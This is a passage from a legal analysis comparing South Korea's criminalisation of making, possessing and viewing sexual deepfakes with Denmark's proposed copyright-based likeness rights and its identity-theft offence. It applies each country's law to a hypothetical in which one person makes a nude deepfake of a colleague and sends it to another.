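Before 2024 the police recorded few of these crimes and often failed to solve them. Kim's *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection* reports that the police suspended 38% of Article 14-2 investigations in 2023, usually because they could not find the suspect. The figure for all digital sex crimes was 11%.

Reports to the police rose from 180 in 2023 to 964 in 2024, according to 백 and 박's count of offences under Articles 14-2 and 14-3. The number of crimes in the official statistics rose less, from 168 to 550. Most of the increase in reports seems to have come before the new law, since the police had counted 812 cases by 25 September, the day before the vote (Star News Korea, 2024). The police detected 1,553 deepfake offences in a 2025 crackdown (Jung, 2026, *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*), but this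 figure may not use the same definition as the earlier ones.

The police figures don't show whether the law deters anyone. The scandal encouraged victims to come forward, and the police began a special crackdown on 28 August 2024 that brought in 367 reports in its first month. The amendment then criminalised conduct that had been legal, which raises the count even if behaviour stays the same. Meanwhile, the tools became easier to use. Recorded cases could therefore rise by much the same amount whether fewer people were making or watching deepfakes or the law was failing completely. Repeated surveys of victimisation would be better evidence.

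Most deepfake suspects are young. Police had caught 387 people for deepfake crimes by late September 2024, and 324 of them (84%) were teenagers. In the 2025 crackdown, teenagers made up about half of the 3,557 people caught, but that total covers all online sex crimes, so the lower share does not show that fewer teenagers are making deepfakes. More than 90% of the deepfake suspects in 2025 were in their teens or twenties. Schools were still dealing with cases in December 2026, when The Korea Daily's *Deepfake Crime* (2026) reported that a high school had expelled a student accused of making and distributing sexual deepfakes of a teacher and other pupils.

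A September 2026 sentencing shows most clearly what the amendment changed. Over six months, a 30-year-old international student made 1,141 sexual deepfakes of seven people, including colleagues in his university laboratory. The Seoul Northern District Court found no evidence that he had distributed any of them. Under the old law, prosecutors would have had to prove that he intended to. The court sentenced him to 18 months in prison and barred him for five years from working in institutions for children, teenagers or disabled people, according to Park (2026), in *International student gets 18 months for creating 1,100 deepfakes of colleagues*. Prosecutors had asked for three years, but his guilty plea, remorse and clean record counted in his favour.

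Sentences for viewing alone are much harder to find. The closest reported case concerns the older offence of possessing secretly filmed footage. According to the law firm Daeryun (2025), a court in Gwangju considered fining a man 2 million won for downloading such footage, but postponed the sentence because most of the files had not downloaded properly. If courts treat deepfakes similarly, a first offender with a few files is unlikely to get close to three years.

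### Is it right to punish viewers?

The argument for punishing viewers is that they contribute to the harm. A chat room with 2,000 members gives people a reason to make deepfakes, for money or status, and under the old law most of those members risked no punishment. Each new viewer also adds to the victim's humiliation. South Korea had punished people since May 2020 for possessing or viewing real sexual images filmed without consent, so it would have been odd to let them view convincing fakes.

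The most obvious difficulty is proving that someone watched a deepfake. Watching a video in a chat room may leave little trace, unlike saving it to a phone, and prosecutors must still show that the viewer knew what it was. In GZERO Media's *South Korea banned deepfakes. Is that a realistic solution for the US?*, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, said that full enforcement would be difficult because the internet is global and people can use VPNs to disguise their location.

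Foreign platforms hold much of the evidence. Korean police sent them 26,697 requests for data and got answers to about 58%. Kim Byung-joon, an official at the agency that asks websites to remove illegal content, said overseas sites rarely comply. The agency can then ask Korean internet providers to block a page, but the original stays online. South Korea was invited in 2023 to join the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cooperation against cybercrime, but has not joined. A police official has urged it to do so.

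The penalty may also be disproportionate. A person who watches one clip faces up to three years in prison, six times the English maximum for making a deepfake. Judges can impose a small fine instead, but a broad offence with a high maximum gives police and prosecutors wide discretion over many people.

Many of those people would be teenagers. Cho Seung-no, a cybercrime investigator in Seoul, said that young suspects often treated deepfakes as entertainment and did not realise they were committing a serious crime. If so, a heavier penalty will not deter them unless somebody tells them about it. But 백 and 박 interpret a 2024 education ministry survey as showing that teenagers know deepfakes are wrong and harmful. Suspects also have an obvious reason to claim ignorance. 백 and 박 suggest teaching pupils how to support victims and how to respond when they see deepfakes, instead of only warning them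 not to offend.

The case for punishing possession seems strong. Possession leaves evidence, and punishing it matches the rule for real images and lets police act against someone with thousands of files even if they cannot prove who made them. The ban on viewing is harder to defend on practical grounds, because police will seldom be able to prove viewing without also finding a saved copy. The ban may still discourage people from joining the chat rooms, but there is no good evidence yet that it does.

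### Korean law applied to A, B and C

In South Korea, anyone who makes a nude deepfake of another person without their consent faces up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won. Before October 2024, prosecutors also had to prove that the maker intended to distribute it. Sending the image to someone else would have helped prove that intent, and is itself an offence with the same maximum penalty.

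C's liability depends on what C knew. If A sent the file without explanation, C commits no crime by opening it without knowing what it is. But if C saves the file, keeping it becomes an offence once C realises that it is a fake nude of B and that B did not agree to it. The offence carries up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won, and it continues until C deletes the file. If C claims to have thought that the picture was real and that B was happy to share it, prosecutors would need messages or other evidence to show otherwise.

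C faces up to seven years in prison for posting the image on a public website, or at least three years if C did it for profit. B can ask the national centre to get the image taken down. If the website is abroad and ignores the request, the authorities may only be able to have it blocked within South Korea.

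## Denmark: a civil right over one's face and voice

Denmark already punishes people who make or share sexual deepfakes. Its new bill covers realistic imitations of any kind, including a fake political speech or a song in a cloned voice, and would give the person imitated a civil right to have them removed from public view. The right would be part of the Copyright Act, although the ministry that drafted the bill does not regard the right as copyright.

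### A bill that has missed two start dates

On 26 June 2025 nine parties, three of them then in government, agreed to protect people against the sharing of digital imitations, according to the Danish culture ministry (Kulturministeriet). Jakob Engel-Schmidt, then culture minister, told *The Guardian* that everybody has a right to their own body, voice and face, as quoted by the copyright researcher Schirru.

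The ministry consulted that summer on a first draft, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret*, which was due to take effect on 31 March 2026. EU countries must send draft rules on online services to the European Commission before adopting them. Denmark sent the Commission its *Act amending the Copyright Act* (2025) on 31 October 2025, with the start postponed to 1 July 2026. The government missed both dates, and the proposal lapsed at the 2026 general election.

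Zenia Stampe, the new culture minister, reintroduced the bill on 8 October 2026 and hopes it can take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Someone had turned a photograph from Stampe's own profile into a video in which she seemed to be speaking. She also mentioned the politician Karsten Hønge, whose likeness people had misused in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland.

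Some press reports called the proposal a law in 2025, when it was only a draft. On the day Stampe introduced the bill, it still needed approval from the Folketing, Denmark's parliament (The News International, *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent*, 2026). It is unclear whether the Folketing has since passed it. Olson (2026) calls it a law in *Denmark's unique deepfake law*, a sponsored article dated 7 December, but this is weak evidence that it passed, given the mistakes in earlier reports.

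The *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, the English version of the text that Denmark sent to the Commission, gives the fullest account of the rules. It includes long explanatory notes, and Danish courts usually give such notes considerable weight. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes the October 2026 bill, which keeps the draft's separate protections for the general public and for performers, and its exception for satire. The bill may differ from the draft in smaller details.

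### Section 73a: protection for everyone

Section 73a would forbid people to make "realistic digitally generated imitations" of someone's physical characteristics available to the public without that person's consent. These characteristics include appearance, voice and movements. Imitating a single characteristic, such as a distinctive voice, would be enough if it could make people believe they are seeing or hearing the real person.

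"Digitally generated" covers ordinary editing software as well as AI. "Realistic" means that people could confuse the imitation with reality. According to the ministry's notes, a lifelike face with discreet fangs or elven ears may still be mistaken for real, unlike one with neon green skin and pink eyes. The rule does not cover a digital portrait that looks like a painting.

An imitation clearly labelled as artificial probably also falls outside section 73a. That makes sense for a fake speech, which does harm when people believe it, but much less sense for a sexual deepfake, which can humiliate the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake. Someone who posts a fake nude with "made with AI" written across it might not infringe the section.

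The Copyright Act's existing definition of making something available to the public covers distributing copies to the public, showing or performing something publicly, and putting it online for people to open when they like. It is therefore lawful under section 73a to make an imitation and keep it, or to show it at a private party.

Consent must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person who publishes the imitation must prove that it was given. The person imitated can withdraw consent at any time, but only for future publication. If the consent formed part of a contract, withdrawing it doesn't cancel the contract, and ordinary contract law governs the consequences.

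The protection would last for 50 years after the year of the person's death. The ministry wanted to spare surviving relatives and prevent fakes from distorting history, but thought permanent protection would restrict expression too much. Section 73a would apply to imitations of foreigners as well as Danes, though the bill does not extend to Greenland or the Faroe Islands. News organisations could show an existing deepfake without consent when reporting on current events requires it, but not merely as an illustration or for entertainment.

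### Section 65a: protection for performers

Danish law already lets performers object if someone records their performance or publishes a recording without permission, but it doesn't protect them against imitation. Section 65a would protect them against realistic digital imitations, such as a new song in a singer's cloned voice, but wouldn't affect a tribute band playing live. A fake television interview with the singer would come under section 73a, because an interview is not an artistic performance.

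This protection also lasts for 50 years after death, but it covers only citizens and residents of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The draft also gives performers' rights to "artists" who do not perform a literary or artistic work, such as acrobats and magicians, who have traditionally lacked those rights for that reason. Athletes remain excluded if their performance shows only skill, endurance or tactics.

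### The satire exception and its limit

Section 73a does not apply to an imitation that is mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society. This exception does not cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, such as their life, health, privacy, reputation or property.

The ministry's examples include a realistic fake of a police chief encouraging people to take the law into their own hands, and one of a well-known person apparently urging the public to make large financial transactions. Courts would consider how obvious the joke is. In a video, both the picture and the sound should make the joke clear, since many people watch with the sound off. Politicians and other public figures must tolerate more than private citizens. The ban can apply even if the publisher doesn't know that the imitation is dangerous misinformation.

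Justitia, a Danish legal think tank, objected that this limit could leave satirists unsure of what they may do, particularly because Danish law does not clearly define misinformation. Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*, a parliamentary question to the minister, repeats the objection and asks whether the government has documented any case in which a deepfake threatened Danish democracy.

The notes to the notified draft define misinformation very broadly, as untrue, misleading or erroneous information that could lead to danger or harm. They require "particularly significant damage" where only reputation is at stake, but under the notes this could include linking someone to illegal or generally condemned conduct, as a lot of political satire does.

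Section 73a doesn't apply to a parody so obvious that nobody could mistake it for reality, because such a parody isn't "realistic". The exception therefore matters only for satire that might fool somebody. This is also the satire most likely to count as misinformation, so Justitia's worry seems justified. Stampe accepts that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it, citing Denmark's strong tradition of satire, though in practice a platform's moderators would usually have to decide first.

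The section on performers would instead apply the Copyright Act's existing exception for parody, caricature and pastiche, under which courts weigh the user's freedom of expression against the harm to the performer's legitimate interests.

### What a person could claim

Neither protection carries a criminal penalty. The person imitated has to bring the case, as Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, a law firm's summary, points out. The remedies are better for performers than for everyone else:

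| Remedy | Ordinary people (section 73a) | Performers (section 65a) |
|---|---|---|
| Court order to remove or destroy the imitation | Yes | Yes |
| Reasonable payment for the use of the imitation | No special right | Yes, if the publisher acted intentionally or negligently |
| Damages for loss, and compensation for non-financial harm | Under general civil law | Under the Copyright Act |
| Liability of sharing platforms under copyright rules | No | Yes |
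| Criminal penalty | None | None |

A court could order removal under section 73a even if the publisher made an honest mistake. Damages are less certain, since Danish civil law generally requires at least negligence. An ordinary person could also rely on older case law, such as a 2010 Danish Supreme Court judgment, which the ministry cites, on compensation for people whose pictures are published unlawfully.

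Platform liability may be the most valuable difference. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, a large content-sharing service can be liable for what its users upload unless it has made serious efforts to prevent infringements. The draft goes beyond the directive by extending the Danish version of this rule to imitations of performances, but not to imitations of ordinary people.

### From a Danish right to a removal notice

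The ministry's main aim is to get platforms to act, not to fill the courts with lawsuits. The EU's Digital Services Act provides the procedure, known as notice and action, by which anyone can report illegal content to a hosting service, which must then decide whether to remove it. That Act mostly leaves it to other EU and national laws to determine what is illegal. A new Danish ban would therefore create a new ground for a notice, which would work roughly as follows:

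1. The person imitated sends the service a link to the deepfake, contact details and an explanation of why it is illegal. Under section 73a the explanation could be short: the video looks real, it imitates me, and I did not consent.
2. If a careful service could recognise from the notice that the content is illegal without detailed legal analysis, the law treats the service as knowing about it. The service can then be liable for the content unless it acts quickly.
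3. The service decides, and tells the person who complained. If it removes the content or restricts access to it, it must also give the uploader reasons.
4. On all but the smallest platforms, either side can challenge the decision through an internal complaints system. They can also go to an independent dispute body or to court.

The Digital Services Act requires services to handle notices in a "timely" way but, unlike the UK's 48-hour rule, sets no fixed deadline. The Danish bill doesn't appear to add one.

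The weak point of the notice system is deciding whether the content is illegal. Karttunen's European Parliament briefing, *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, notes that a notice must explain precisely, and with enough support, why the content is illegal. A clear ban makes that easier, but an uploader may reply that the person consented or that the video is satire, and a moderator has no good way to check. Removing the video is probably the safer choice for the company, which helps victims but means some satire will be removed too.

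Removal may also be limited to Denmark. As Karttunen explains, very large platforms could comply by geo-blocking, which hides the content from users there but leaves it available elsewhere. This is less of a problem for sexual deepfakes, because an EU directive requires all member states to criminalise at least some public sharing of them, and many platforms forbid them everywhere. Other countries may have nothing like section 73a to cover a fake interview. All the EU's culture and media ministers except Hungary's have signed a declaration that citizens must have protection against such replicas, and the Danish minister said that Ireland planned to follow the Danish rules. Australia's proposed likeness right would serve a similar purpose, but these are all still plans.

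### What section 264e already punishes

Section 264e of the Danish Criminal Code, on identity theft, matters more to victims of sexual deepfakes than anything in the bill. It makes it a crime to disclose, without justification, material in which someone's name, image or other information "has been used to improperly manipulate that person's appearance". A separate paragraph makes it a crime to create such material if it is sexual, even if the maker never shares it. The maximum sentence for either offence is six months in prison, the same as for the English offence of making sexual deepfakes.

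Consent makes the disclosure lawful. The word "improperly" also lets courts excuse parody, art and some purely private uses. The victim must ordinarily bring a private prosecution, although public prosecutors can take over some cases at the victim's request. After a conviction, the court can order the offender, or someone else with access to the material, to delete it.

Other Danish laws cover parts of the problem:

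- Defamation carries up to one year in prison, or two in serious cases.
- Marketing law and a Supreme Court judgment from 1965 restrict the commercial use of a person's image without consent.
- Data protection law can apply if a fake contains enough information to identify someone.

Some experts cited by Karttunen argue that a new right adds little to existing law and that governments should concentrate on enforcement. For sexual deepfakes they are mostly right. Material that breaks section 264e is already illegal content under the Digital Services Act, so a victim can send a notice. The bill would spare the victim from showing that the manipulation was improper or that the publisher acted intentionally. It would add much more for a politician in a harmless-looking fake interview or a singer whose voice someone has cloned, since neither may be able to show defamation, commercial use or an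 improper purpose.

Neither the bill nor section 264e targets companies that supply nudification tools. The EU is dealing with those separately. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted for an EU-wide ban on AI for sexualised deepfakes, according to Kammer's *EU-Parlament beschließt Verbot von KI für sexualisierte Deepfakes* (2026).

### Does the right belong in the Copyright Act?

Bernt Hugenholtz, a Dutch copyright professor, argued in August 2025 that Denmark had the right idea but the wrong legal framework. Copyright traditionally helps people share creative work by letting them license it for money, whereas this bill is meant to stop people from sharing deepfakes. The Folketing's culture committee put his criticism to the minister that October (Folketinget, 2025).

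The two protections are also different kinds of right. Section 65a fits the description of a neighbouring right well, since such rights are related to copyright but protect something other than an author's work, such as a performance. Section 73a is closer to a personality right, which protects a person's identity rather than anything they have created. Ordinary copyright would rarely help the person in a photograph, because a face is not an original work and the photographer usually owns the copyright.

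The ministry largely agrees. Its notes describe section 73a as a supplement to Denmark's unwritten rules on personality, and not as copyright or one of the Act's existing neighbouring rights. The notified draft also renames the law the "Copyright etc. Act", a change the ministry seems to have added after the summer consultation. The ministry chose this Act because the new protection is closely related to performers' protection, and because copyright law already governs much of the material people use to make imitations.

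That is an argument from convenience, but Hugenholtz's objection has limited force against section 73a as drafted. The section leaves out the Copyright Act's rules on collective licensing, and a person can withdraw consent. His objection applies better to section 65a, which applies the rules on transferring rights, collective licensing and creditors' claims. However, according to the notes, people can transfer the right to use an imitation under section 73a by agreement. A model or actor with little bargaining power could sign away more than they intended, and their main safeguard is the requirement that consent be specific and informed.

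KreaKom, a trade association for creative agencies, argued that special Danish rules would stifle creativity and slow the development of AI. The MP Katrine Daugaard asked in Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 27* (2025) whether the government had considered an EU-wide solution instead. The ministry expects only a limited economic effect on business. But a film or games company that uses lifelike digital doubles would need to keep proof of consent for each person, perhaps under rules that differ between countries. The draft exempts agreements made before the law takes effect.

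The Commission responded on 3 February 2026 under the notification directive's article on comments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act*. Denmark must take such comments into account as far as possible, but they don't block a bill. They could still matter later, because under the Digital Services Act, content that breaks a national law is illegal content only if that law complies with EU law. A platform could therefore contest a Danish notice by arguing that section 73a does not comply.

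### Danish law applied to A, B and C

In Denmark, A probably commits a crime under section 264e by making the nude image of B, and faces a fine or up to six months in prison. Section 73a would not change this, because it does not cover making an imitation.

A's private message to C would almost certainly not make the image available to the public. C is one person whom A chose, and the EU's Court of Justice has generally interpreted "the public" in copyright law as an indeterminate and fairly large number of people. A message to a large group chat would be a harder case. The Copyright Act treats some performances for a large group within a business as public, so A might infringe section 73a by sending the image to the whole workplace.

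Section 264e has no such requirement. It punishes disclosure, and sending the image to C is probably enough. A might argue that the use was purely private and so not improper, but a court seems unlikely to accept that for a fake nude of a colleague who did not consent.

C breaks neither section by opening and saving the image. Posting it on a public website would infringe section 73a if the image looks real, unless C could prove that B had consented. Believing the picture was genuine would not be a defence to that infringement, but it could matter to a charge under section 264e, which requires intent. If C knew what the image was, posting it is also a crime with a maximum sentence of six months.

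B can report the post to the website under the Digital Services Act and, if the bill becomes law, should cite both sections. Section 264e would be the safer ground if C had labelled the image as AI-generated. B could also ask a court to order the image's removal and claim compensation from C under general civil law. But if the website blocks the page only in Denmark, B's friends and colleagues abroad could still see it.
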